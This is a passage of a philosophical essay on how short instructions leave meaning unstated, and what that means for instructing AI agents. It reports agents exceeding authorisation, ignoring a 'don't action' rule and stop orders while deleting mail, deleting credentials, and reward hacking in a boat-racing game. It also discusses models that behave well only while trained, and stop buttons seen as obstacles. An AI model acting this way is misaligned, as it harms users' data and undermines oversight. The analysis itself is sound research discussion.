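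Burton-Roberts finds much of this convincing but objects to the word "never". Carston often weakens it to "virtually never" or "seldom if ever", and a general statement such as "Humans are mammals" looks like an exception. Burton-Roberts also insists that explicitness comes in degrees, which matter most to someone writing a prompt. The sentence about Mary Jones leaves a stranger far less to work out than "She put it there", even if neither is complete.

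In *Conversation with Robyn Carston* (2023), Carston told Edoardo Vaccargiu that her disagreement with philosophers who think every sentence expresses at least a minimal proposition wasn't so large after all. Both sides accept that the meaning hearers get from the words alone is typically not what the speaker wants to communicate. She also thinks the line between what words encode and what hearers infer differs from person to person. A musician may have a stored meaning for "colourful" as applied to music, whereas Carston has to work it out. A brother who asks for a "colourful" toast could run into the same difference.

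### Cutting grass and cutting cake

Searle himself later supplied some of the best evidence that wording cannot carry the whole of a meaning. In *Literal meaning*, an essay first published in 1978, he rejected the idea that sentences have a literal meaning independent of any context. Recanati quotes his best-known example, from 1980. If you tell someone to cut the grass and they stab it with a knife, they haven't done what you asked. The same is true if you tell them to cut the cake and they run a lawnmower over it. Yet Searle maintains that "cut" is literal and has the same meaning in both orders.

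The difference comes from what Searle calls the Background, the assumptions and practical abilities that people bring to a sentence. A different background can change what the same order requires. At a business that sells turf in strips, "cut the grass" could mean slicing it into strips. Similarly, someone who orders a steak in a restaurant doesn't tell the waiter that it shouldn't arrive encased in concrete, because they take that for granted.

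Searle argued that no sentence could state all the background assumptions its meaning depends on, because there is no definite number of them and any clause that states one relies on others. Navarro-Reyes illustrates this with the instruction to cut a cake. More detailed instructions might say to use something similar to a knife, with the cutting edge facing the cake, and to keep the pieces below a certain size. They would still leave open how similar to a knife the tool must be, whether the cuts can be horizontal, whether the pieces can be circles, and whether it is enough to cut the surface. Someone could write down an answer to each of these questions, but the answers would raise further questions.

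Navarro-Reyes also thinks Searle includes too much in literal meaning. If a customer orders a hamburger and the waiter brings one encased in concrete, the customer has received what he ordered, but in a useless form. If the waiter brings a pizza encased in concrete, the customer hasn't received what he ordered at all. People could use the same English sentence to order a hamburger in an interplanetary restaurant that packs all its food in concrete for the journey. So the words exclude the pizza, but only the background excludes the concrete. In the brother's prompt, the word "toast" likewise rules out a lease, but only the background rules out a toast with every word spelled backwards.

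Searle maintained that his two positions were compatible, and Recanati looks for a reading on which they are. One possibility, which Recanati calls local expressibility, is that a speaker can state any single assumption but never all of them at once. He notes that this is too weak for Searle's original purpose, which was to show that studying what sentences mean and studying what people do with them are the same study.

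Recanati also rejects the idea that thoughts depend on the background just as sentences do. If they did, a sentence could match a thought exactly, although neither would settle everything by itself. The sentence "Cut the grass" keeps its meaning whether the speaker wants the grass mown or sliced, but an order to mow is a different order from an order to slice, because an order is defined partly by what would count as obeying it.

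Local expressibility is nearly all the brother needs. He can't list everything he takes for granted about weddings, but he can write "mention Dad" to state the assumption that the reader is likely to get wrong. Readers are unlikely to get most of his other assumptions wrong, just as they would know not to serve a steak encased in concrete.

### Rules for reading rules

If a clause needs interpreting, the writer could add a rule for interpreting it, but that rule can also be interpreted in different ways. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines a worker with a table that lists written signs in one column and pictures of building stones in the other. The worker reads straight across from a sign to its picture, while someone else might read the table diagonally. We could add a diagram with arrows to show how to read the table, but then we can imagine further rules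 for reading the arrows. Even a signpost could be read as directing travellers the opposite way from where its finger points.

In another example, a teacher trains a pupil to continue number series and tests him on numbers up to 1000. When asked to continue the "+2" series beyond that, the pupil writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012 and insists that he is going on in the same way. He naturally understands the order as other people would understand "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000 ...". The teacher can't correct him by repeating the earlier examples, because they fit both readings.

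The philosopher Saul Kripke developed this into a more general challenge in 1982, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes in detail. Suppose a woman has never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, "quus":

x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise

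Every sum she has done fits quus as well as plus. If she meant quus by "plus" and wants to keep using the word the same way, she should answer 5. Kripke agrees that this suggestion is absurd, but he asks what fact about her makes it false. The sceptic doesn't question her memory or her arithmetic. If she says that she learned a general rule for adding, the sceptic can reinterpret the words of that rule in a similarly deviant way.

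One reply is that she meant plus because she is disposed to give the sum when asked. The Encyclopedia sets out several objections. Some numbers are too large for her to grasp in a lifetime, so she has no disposition to add them. The sceptic can then define a new quus that differs from plus only for those numbers. People also make systematic mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry will say that 19 + 19 is 28. If her dispositions determine what she means, she has correctly calculated some other function, but we want to say that she added wrongly.

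Simon Blackburn answers the point about large numbers by comparing people with a glass. A glass is disposed to break if struck on Alpha Centauri, although it could never get there. Perhaps people also have dispositions that extend beyond what they can do. Paul Boghossian objects that the glass could break there without changing its nature, whereas a person might need a brain the size of the universe to add the largest numbers.

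Kripke, on Wittgenstein's behalf, offers a "sceptical solution" that does without any fact that determines which rule a person follows. A community can say that Jones means addition if his answers agree with everyone else's often enough and are not bizarrely wrong, which is useful to know if Jones is a grocer, for example. Critics argue that this solution undermines itself, because the community would also be following a rule, and the sceptic has denied that any fact determines which one.

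The quus problem offers little support for the argument about prompts. A page of definitions for "plus" wouldn't solve it, because the sceptic could reinterpret those words too. The problem also applies to the speaker as much as to the hearer, so if no fact determines what the brother meant by "two minutes", there is no fact for a reader to miss.

### Rabbits and parts of rabbits

W. V. Quine raised a related problem about translation in *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist studying an unknown language notices that people say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", but it might also mean "undetached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage of a rabbit's life". Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts and a stage of its life. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first need a translation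 of "the same as", and could adjust that translation to suit any of the three meanings.

Quine concluded that two translation manuals could both fit everything speakers are disposed to say and still conflict with each other, with no further fact to make either one correct. Other philosophers dispute this, but even if he was right, the indeterminacy wouldn't affect someone ordering dinner, because a cook using either manual would make the same dish.

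The pupil's interpretation, by contrast, eventually produces different numbers from the teacher's. A user has reason to worry about interpretations like his, which match the intended one in every case so far but give a different result in a new case.

### Which misreadings are worth excluding

Wittgenstein thought the regress begins when we assume that following a rule always requires interpreting it, by which he meant replacing one statement of the rule with another. He didn't conclude that understanding is impossible. People learn to follow signposts through training, and there is an established custom of using them. Someone who walks the way a signpost points usually hasn't considered any alternatives.

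Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* argues that an explanation only has to prevent misunderstandings that would otherwise occur, not remove every possible doubt. The instruction "Stand roughly here" may work perfectly well. A customer who gave a joiner a table's width to the nearest thousandth of an inch would be more exact, but probably wouldn't get a better table.

An endless list of possible misreadings can be harmless. Suppose a reader gives the intended meaning of "two minutes" a probability of 99% and spreads the remaining 1% over infinitely many misreadings, each half as likely as the one before. The total entropy is only about 0.1 bits. Not saying whether to mention the father leaves a full bit if both options are equally likely, so one ordinary omission can leave ten times as much uncertainty as infinitely many far-fetched misreadings.

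This reply depends on who is reading. Navarro-Reyes argues that two people can check whether they share a definition by stating it, but they can't check whether they share a background this way, because they could never state all of it. They find out that their backgrounds differ when they misunderstand each other. People who grew up in similar surroundings have good reason to expect few surprises about cakes and lawns. Writers have less experience with a new kind of reader, and a model might make a misreading that no cousin would consider. Wittgenstein himself treated whether a particular signpost leaves room for doubt as an empirical question.

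### Knowledge that its holder can't put into words

Words need a background, and people may also know things they can't put into words at all. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that "we can know more than we can tell". We can recognise a familiar face among thousands, but usually can't say how we do it. Similarly, most cyclists can't explain how they keep their balance, and a beginner who memorised the physics would still fall off.

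Wittgenstein compares knowing how high Mont Blanc is, how people use the word "game", and how a clarinet sounds. It would be odd to know the mountain's height but be unable to say it, whereas it isn't odd to know the sound of a clarinet without being able to describe it. Searle's principle looks most plausible for facts like the height of Mont Blanc.

The brother can tell whether a teasing line would make his sister laugh or hurt her, but he may not be able to state a rule that separates the two. If he can't, a longer prompt would help only up to a point.

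He can still convey some of this knowledge by other means. He can supply jokes she liked, or reject a line in a draft because it would upset her. Polanyi noted that police could recover a witness's memory of a face by having the witness choose from pictures of features, although the witness still couldn't say how they chose. Models also learn much of their skill from examples, without anyone stating the rules. Tacit knowledge therefore limits what the brother can describe more than what he can communicate.

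Knowing what one wants is also different from knowing how to do it. A customer can order a bicycle without being able to explain how to ride one. Much of the tacit knowledge in a good toast, such as how long to pause before a joke, belongs to whoever writes or delivers it, so the brother doesn't need to put it in the prompt.

### Whether training on text is enough

These problems affect human readers as well as machines, but in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that language models have a further one. They distinguish the form of language, such as marks on a page, from its meaning, which they define as the relation between form and communicative intent. This intent concerns something outside language, and understanding an utterance means recovering it. They argue that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning because it has no access to intent.

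They illustrate this with two people stranded on separate islands, who message each other through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows nothing about life on land, but it learns the patterns in the messages so well that it can cut the cable and answer in place of one of the islanders. Small talk goes smoothly. Then the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus has never encountered bears or sticks and can't connect the words with anything, so it can't give useful advice.

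In another example, a system learns from a huge collection of Java programs but never sees what any of them does when it runs. Bender and Koller argue that it would be unreasonable to expect such a system to execute a program, because nothing in its training showed what the code means.

In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill answer the claim that meaning is impossible without direct contact with the world. They argue that much of a word's meaning consists in its conceptual role, which is how the concept relates to other concepts, as "sister" does to "brother", "parent" and "female". People understand many words for things they have never encountered, and some for things that don't exist. A model's internal states could be related to one another in similar ways even if it learned them from text. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that researchers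 can't tell whether a model grasps meanings from its architecture or training task alone, and have to examine how its internal states are related. Their argument leaves open how much meaning any given model has captured.

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that the words a language model produces may refer to things in the world. They draw on a philosophical tradition, associated with Kripke and Hilary Putnam, that traces what a word refers to through the history of its use. In a standard example, someone has heard only that Peano discovered certain axioms, which in fact came from Dedekind. When she says "Peano", she still refers to Peano, because she got the name from people who got it from others, in a chain that leads back to him. The text that models learn from has the same kind of history, which Mandelkern and Linzen argue may be enough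 for the models' words to refer. The word "Lisbon" in a generated toast could then refer to the city, even though the model has no direct experience of it.

Reference still falls short of communicative intent. A model's output could refer to the bride's father without showing any grasp of why the brother wanted him mentioned. Bender and Koller make one claim about how words relate to the world and another about reading people's intentions, and Mandelkern and Linzen answer only the first.

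In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that models such as ChatGPT understand language and have beliefs and intentions. They start from ordinary descriptions of what models do, such as answering questions, and argue that answering a question implies knowledge, which implies belief. A sceptic will reply that the ordinary description already assumes too much, so the argument is most useful for making sceptics explain exactly what models lack.

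*The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) reports experiments with small models trained on conversations in which each word had one token for an object in the surroundings and a separate one for the spoken word. The models learned to use the "box" in the scene to predict the spoken word "box", and the researchers traced this process to particular parts of the network. Because the scene also consisted of symbols, the main experiment shows how a model can link words to a description of its surroundings, but it doesn't help resolve the philosophical dispute about contact with the world.

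Bender and Koller's thesis also covers less than it did in 2020, because it concerns training on form alone. Developers now train many models on images and sound as well as text, and reward them for writing programs that pass tests. Such tests supply the kind of evidence the Java example lacked.

### Missing information and missing understanding

A reader can fail because the text leaves out information or because the reader doesn't understand the information it contains. We can tell which by asking whether a perfect human reader would fail on the same text. A speechwriter who knew everything about weddings and grief but had never met the brother's family would have to guess about the father from the seven words, just as a model does. The agent that sent Daniel $30 instead of requesting it misunderstood its instruction, which left out nothing important.

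The octopus has no experience of the world above water, and the messages it intercepted contained nothing about bears. A language model is trained on a large part of the web, including a great deal of text about bears, sticks and weapons. If the model gives good advice, that shows the octopus fails partly because it had so little to read, though it doesn't prove that the model understands the islander as a person would.

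The argument from short prompts supports the claim about missing information. Its central premise is that a short text and its context settle only part of what the writer means. That would be true whatever sort of mind read the text, and even if Bender and Koller were completely wrong about language models. A toast that leaves out the father therefore isn't evidence for their view, since the ideal speechwriter could leave him out too.

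If they are right that a model can't recover intentions from words, it may also misunderstand any details the user adds. The experiments on detail are evidence against an extreme version of this worry, because models met requirements much more often when the prompt stated them. So in practice models use what users tell them, whether or not that amounts to understanding.

In real cases the two problems can overlap. Suppose the brother adds, "It's the first big family occasion since we lost Dad." A perceptive reader would take this as a reason to mention him gently, or at least to ask, while a poor reader might use the same sentence only to avoid thanking both parents. Comparing a model with skilled human readers of the same prompt would show how much of its error comes from poor reading. The errors that even the best readers make would be a better estimate of what the brother left out.

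## What the gap means for giving instructions to powerful AI

If the AI writes the brother a bad toast, he can ask for another before the wedding. People who worry about very capable AI have mostly focused on requests that a system carries out before anyone can object, and they have often illustrated the problem with stories about wishes.

### The outcome pump

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), imagines a device called the Outcome Pump. It contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. The user can also give each outcome x its own reset probability, r(x), which changes the odds:

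P(x with the pump) ∝ P(x) × (1 − r(x))

If r is 99% for heads and 1% for tails, a fair coin comes up tails 99 times as often as heads.

In the story, the user's elderly mother is inside a burning building, and the user is in a wheelchair and can't go in. The pump doesn't accept English, so the user shows it a photograph of their mother and sets it so that a reset becomes less likely the farther she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. The pump has an Emergency Regret Button and resets nearly every future in which the user presses it, but a burning beam flattens the user before they can reach it.

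If the wish also forbids explosions, the mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck instead. Yudkowsky argues that the user would never finish adding such clauses, because people don't even think of the plans they would hate most. The user also cares about much more than where the mother is. A rescue that leaves her badly burned is worse than one that leaves her unhurt, and a rescue in which the family dog dies is acceptable, but one in which a stranger dies may not be. Yudkowsky grants that a finite description of all these judgments exists, but he thinks it would be long, and he concludes that no wish is safe unless it includes an entire human morality.

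Human readers give far-fetched misreadings of "two minutes" almost no weight, so writers don't have to rule them out. The pump weighs outcomes only by their physical likelihood and their score, without reading anything, so its user has to rule out things that no listener would consider.

The formula shows that the disaster also depends on how strongly the user rewards distance. Suppose firefighters have one chance in ten of carrying the mother out, and an explosion that throws her clear has one chance in a million. If the pump resets every future in which she is still inside and leaves the rest alone, a rescue remains 100,000 times as likely as the explosion. The explosion becomes more likely than the rescue only if the user rewards distance so steeply that 1 − r is more than 100,000 times as large for the explosion as for the rescue. A crude wish is therefore much more dangerous when a system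 searches for the highest possible score than when it accepts an ordinary outcome that fits the description.

### Perverse instantiation and "do what I mean"

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "perverse instantiation" for this kind of failure, in which a system achieves the goal it was given in a way that defeats the purpose. In an example from *Superintelligence 12*, a reading guide to the book, someone asks an AI to make people smile, and it manipulates their facial muscles. A commentary from the think tank IEET explains that programmers overlook such methods because their own habits of thought rule them out, and an AI may not share those habits.

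According to the reading guide, Bostrom argues that a very intelligent system would know what its programmers meant, but its goal would still be to produce smiles.

One could instead try to build a machine whose goal is to do what its user means. In the 1960s, the computer scientist Warren Teitelman wrote a program called DWIM, short for "Do What I Mean", which corrected mistakes such as misspelled names in Lisp programs. In a story from the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, a user at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto typed a command to delete all files with names ending in a dollar sign, which were his backups. There were none, so DWIM interpreted the command as one to delete every file, and he lost about half a dozen before he could stop it.

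His command was correct, and a machine that followed it literally would have deleted nothing. Guessing what people mean can do more damage than following their words literally, so a system that guesses also has to judge when its guess is good enough to act on.

Yudkowsky goes further, saying that the only safe genie is one that shares all your standards. You could tell it "I wish for you to do what I should wish for", but you wouldn't need to say anything. But what someone should wish for may differ from what they meant. The brother had asked for a joke about the first husband, and a machine that aimed at what he should wish for might quietly drop it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules warn against this kind of substitution.

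### Knowing what people want and pursuing it

Language models do much of what Teitelman's program attempted. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argues that this should make Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) more optimistic. According to Barnett, they had expected it to be hard to specify a function that tells good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as an ordinary person does. GPT-4 came close to being such a function, because anyone could describe an outcome to it and get a sensible verdict in plain English. It also usually did what its users intended.

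Barnett argues that people can now consult and use AI's understanding of human values. He stresses that he isn't accusing MIRI of believing that AI would lack this understanding. The full wish may be as long as Yudkowsky says, but an instruction to ask a language model whether an outcome is good is very short, just as one line of code can call a large library. Barnett accepted a similar summary of his position in the discussion below his essay.

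Yudkowsky replied there that he had never thought a superintelligence would have trouble predicting what people approve of, and that the hard part is getting it to prefer those things. He argued that the complexity of human values matters because all of it has to get into the system's preferences, and a system can understand human values accurately without being motivated by them. (In 2024 he added a note to the essay on wishes making the same point.) Another participant pointed out that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is also a short instruction, and nobody thinks it solves the problem. Someone else answered that a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks context, while a language model could be part of the system that makes the decision.

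The best reason to think preferences are harder to instil than knowledge is that wrong preferences are harder to detect during training. A system with false beliefs about people makes bad predictions, which training corrects, but a system that understands people perfectly can predict well even if it doesn't want what they want. If it also knows what its trainers reward, it may behave well during training too, so its good behaviour is only weak evidence of what it would do once it no longer needed their approval.

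Barnett's side also has a strong reply, which is that developers reward models for what they do as well as for what they predict, and can reward carrying out people's intentions as directly as they like. If a model then carries out those intentions across a huge range of requests, anyone who says it merely predicts what people want should give evidence for that. Several participants asked for such evidence.

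A comment by Vojta Kovarik comes closest to the central question. Kovarik grants that current models care about people's preferences, but asks whether powerful ones would do so robustly. That would require them to have no competing aims, apply those preferences correctly in new situations, and keep doing so when pursuing a goal much more intensely.

On ordinary requests, Barnett seems to be right. A current model asked to help get someone out of a burning building will suggest calling the fire brigade. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, has acknowledged that neither he nor Yudkowsky expected AI to handle language so well so early. But more good answers won't settle the rest of the dispute, because both sides predict them. Better evidence would come from cases where what the user wants differs from what training rewarded.

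### Incomplete contracts

People delegate work all the time without writing down an entire morality. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare instructing AI to writing contracts, a problem that economists and legal scholars have studied for decades. A complete contract would specify what each party must do in every possible situation. People routinely can't write one, because they can't foresee every situation, drafting takes effort, and some terms would depend on facts that no court could check. Even a simple promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

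Parties to a contract sometimes leave gaps deliberately, because they plan to renegotiate once they know more or expect a judge to settle the question later with better information. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find similar reasons why the rewards used to train AI are incomplete. Designers overlook side effects, decide that further work isn't worthwhile, don't know how to build the reward they want, or plan to revise it. In one case they cite, OpenAI rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing game, and it circled the targets without finishing the race.

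Contracts work despite their gaps because law and custom supply the missing terms. If a contract for peas doesn't say they must be edible, a court would still find that they had to be, and the supplier knows this in advance. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose building AI that can use law and custom to fill the gaps in an instruction, as people do.

Some of that structure now exists for AI. Models have learned much custom from text, developers' written rules supply default terms, and clarifying questions allow renegotiation. The courts are harder to replace. They make someone pay after a breach, and everyone else learns from their rulings what to expect. An AI agent has no money to lose, so the company that built it or the person who used it has to bear any penalty.

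The comparison is weaker when it comes to motives. Human contractors have interests of their own, so a contract has to give them a reason to do the job well. An AI system should in principle have no goals except those its designers give it. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that once the stated reward differs from what people want, the system and the people still work towards different things.

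### Three ways an instruction can fail

Barnett distinguishes two ways instructions can fail: they don't capture what the person wants, or whoever receives them doesn't want to obey. Agents also fail in a third way, by losing or ignoring a clear instruction.

Some AI systems fail because their instructions or rewards leave out something people wanted. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes a coding agent that was told to clean up some files and deleted everything it found, including the only copy of a live system's credentials. The agent that paid the overdue tickets after a user told it to "handle" a request failed in the same way, as did the boat-racing system, whose reward left out finishing the race.

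An AI can lose or ignore a wish that the user has stated. On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected the open-source agent OpenClaw to her real email account. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to." It began deleting messages. She told it to stop from her phone, but it kept going until she ran to her computer.

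A more detailed prompt wouldn't have helped Yue, because her rule already covered this situation. The same setup had worked for weeks on a smaller test inbox. The real inbox was much bigger, and the rule seems to have disappeared when the software compressed the mail to fit the model's working memory. If so, the data processing inequality implies that no model, however intelligent, could have recovered the rule from the compressed text.

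The agent later wrote that it remembered the rule and had violated it. That is poor evidence that it knowingly ignored the rule, because Yue's question had just reminded it of the rule. Its failure to stop when she ordered it to is harder to explain by compression, because those orders were new. The agent may not have received them until it finished a batch of work, or it may have disregarded them.

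**The wish was understood but not pursued.** Bostrom and Yudkowsky worry about this failure, which is the hardest to identify from outside. Researchers could test for it by saving the exact text the model had when it acted. If the rule is missing from that text, the software lost it. If the rule is present, they can give a copy of the model the same text and ask whether the user would approve of the action. If the copy says yes, it has misread the instruction, like the agent that sent Daniel $30 instead of requesting it. If it says no, the original probably understood and went ahead anyway. Nobody appears to have run this test on Yue's agent.

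These problems need different remedies. More detail and better questions help with unstated wishes. Software can keep a rule from getting lost by storing it separately and repeating it before every action. Neither remedy helps much if the system understands what the user wants but pursues something else. Developers would have to correct that in training.

### One run in five

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents do things their users haven't authorised. It expands 44 real cases into 286 tasks. Each task specifies the user's instruction, what counts as completing it, and one or more specific actions that would exceed the agent's authority. In one task, the agent may consult a forum about a programming error but has no permission to post there from the user's account.

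Each of four models attempted every task at two levels of reasoning effort and in three kinds of agent software, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of them. The best combination did so in 10.5% of runs and the worst in 26.6%.

Much of this 19.2% figure probably reflects limits that users implied but didn't state. Zhang and colleagues checked that nothing in the tasks gave away the boundary, and the pressures they built in include vague instructions and ambiguous phrases. For example, an agent has to infer from "suggest which messages to delete" that it shouldn't delete any. Other tasks involve information that was stated and then lost, such as a detail defining the boundary that gets buried in a large amount of material. The figure combines all of these cases. It also doesn't measure how often agents knew that the user would object, because the study recorded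 only what they did.

Zhang and colleagues claim too much when they write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to exceed its authorisation in one of them. They designed the tasks around situations known to make this more likely, and 118 of the 286 contain malicious material planted by a third party. But they counted only the actions they had listed in advance, so they will have missed others. They also caution that the results may not hold for models other than the four they tested.

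In the study, agents overstepped about as often with low reasoning effort (19.3%) as with high (19.1%). In 87 matched pairs of tasks, they overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than under malicious ones (17.6%). They overstepped somewhat less often when the action would cause direct harm (17.9% compared with 20.8%), but that difference could easily be chance.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that did not. Asking may not explain the difference, because the agents chose when to ask, and careful agents may both ask more and overstep less. The simulated user also had a fixed intention and always refused unauthorised proposals, whereas a busy person might approve one without reading it.

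### The Genie coefficient

In *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"* (July 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan proposed a measure of how far an agent's behaviour departs from what its user meant. They named it after the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality, and described two types of failure.

A "Dionysus" failure, named after the god who granted King Midas his wish, satisfies the user's words but not their intention. For example, an agent asked to deal with spam calls changes the user's phone number. A "golem" failure achieves what the user wanted but harms other things in the process, as when an agent asked to buy a concert ticket poses as millions of buyers and crowds out everyone else. A single task can involve both failures. The measure excludes plain errors, such as reporting the wrong quarter's figures, and attacks by outsiders,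 so it would not cover the malicious tasks in the study by Zhang and colleagues.

The standard is whether the system did what a reasonable person would have taken the request to mean. Each test would include a tempting option that fits the request's wording but a reasonable person would reject. Some tasks would be impossible to complete honestly. Testers would run the same model in different agent software, since the software determines which tools the model has and how freely it acts. They would score the two types of failure separately and together, judge systems by their worst behaviour, and weight failures by the harm they would cause. They would also have to measure whether the agent gets its work done, because an agent that refuses everything or asks endless questions would otherwise get a perfect score.

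Schneier and Raghavan don't give a formula, and the choice of weights could change how agents rank. Suppose one agent archives a message without permission in 20 tasks out of 100, and another deletes a whole inbox in one task out of 100. By a simple count, the first is 20 times as bad. If deleting the inbox is 500 times as harmful as archiving a message, the second is 25 times as bad. Zhang and colleagues would object to looking only at harm, because they regard any action beyond the agent's authority as a failure, even if it causes no harm.

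Reasonable people also disagree about whether an action goes beyond a request. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, a performer asks an AI agent to send a booking agent the dates of some shows, and it also sends the venues, cities and ticket tiers. A human judge thought this exceeded the request, but an AI judge thought it was helpful context. Such disagreements occurred in only 3 of 100 runs, though the study had just one human judge. A benchmark could have several people judge each case and report how often they disagree.

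Commenters on Schneier and Raghavan's essay raised other objections. One argued that no set of tests can cover everything an agent might do, and that models may recognise when someone is testing them. Another doubted that testers could keep the agents contained, and quoted a news report that OpenAI's models, with their safeguards turned off for a test, had just broken out of the test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. These objections are reasons not to treat a good score as proof of safety, but a poor score would still be useful.

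On legal responsibility, Schneier and Raghavan suggest that users should answer for the plain intent of their requests, and that if an AI betrays a request's reasonable meaning, that should count as the AI's misbehaviour. A reader named Chris Heinz replied that anyone who chooses to use unreliable technology is responsible for the result. Both could be partly right, since contract law already divides losses between parties, but calling the betrayal the AI's misbehaviour doesn't settle who pays.

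### Why the same gap costs more when a system acts

When a system only answers, the user sees a wrong guess before it affects anything. If the brother's assistant drafts an email to twelve relatives and one sentence gives away his surprise, he can delete that sentence, but he can't take the email back once the assistant has sent it.

An agent also makes many guesses before anyone checks its work. If it takes 50 steps and has an independent 1% chance of guessing wrong at each, the chance of at least one wrong guess is 39%. Later steps may then build on the mistake.

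In *Stop treating AI agents like mind readers* (2026), Mikhail Voloshin, who runs a software firm, recommends treating an agent like an intern. Someone who asks an intern to summarise trends in jewellery doesn't hand over the client list or the authority to sign contracts. Voloshin imagines a small jeweller telling an agent to "increase visibility" and finding that it has promised large retailers more than the workshop can make. An agent without the authority to make commitments could have misread the request just as badly but done far less damage.

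Limited permissions work no matter how the instruction fails. Yue wanted suggestions, so the agent only needed permission to read her mail. With read-only access, it could have lost her rule when the conversation was compressed and still deleted nothing, because the mail system would have enforced the limit.

Permissions give only coarse control, however. They can stop an agent from posting on a forum it should only read, but not from including too much in an email it is supposed to send. Many tasks also require permission to change something.

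For those tasks, it helps if the agent's steps can be undone. An agent can move messages to a folder instead of deleting them, or change a copy of a program instead of the original. Suppose a user would lose 200 minutes to a wrong deletion if it were permanent, but only 5 if they could undo it, and they notice 90% of such mistakes in time. The average loss falls from 200 minutes to 24.5 (0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 200). Unnoticed mistakes account for 20 of those minutes, so a clear record of what the agent did, which helps the user notice mistakes, is nearly as valuable as the ability to undo them.

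An agent can ask for approval before each step that can't be reversed, such as sending a message or publishing private code. If it also asks before every minor step, people will probably start approving without reading.

All these protections assume that the agent can't get around them. That is reasonable for most of today's mistakes, because an agent that has lost a rule has no particular reason to attack the mail system. It is less reasonable for a very capable system that pursues a goal regardless of what its user meant. For such a system, a permission or a stop button is one more obstacle to the goal, as the Regret Button was for the Outcome Pump.
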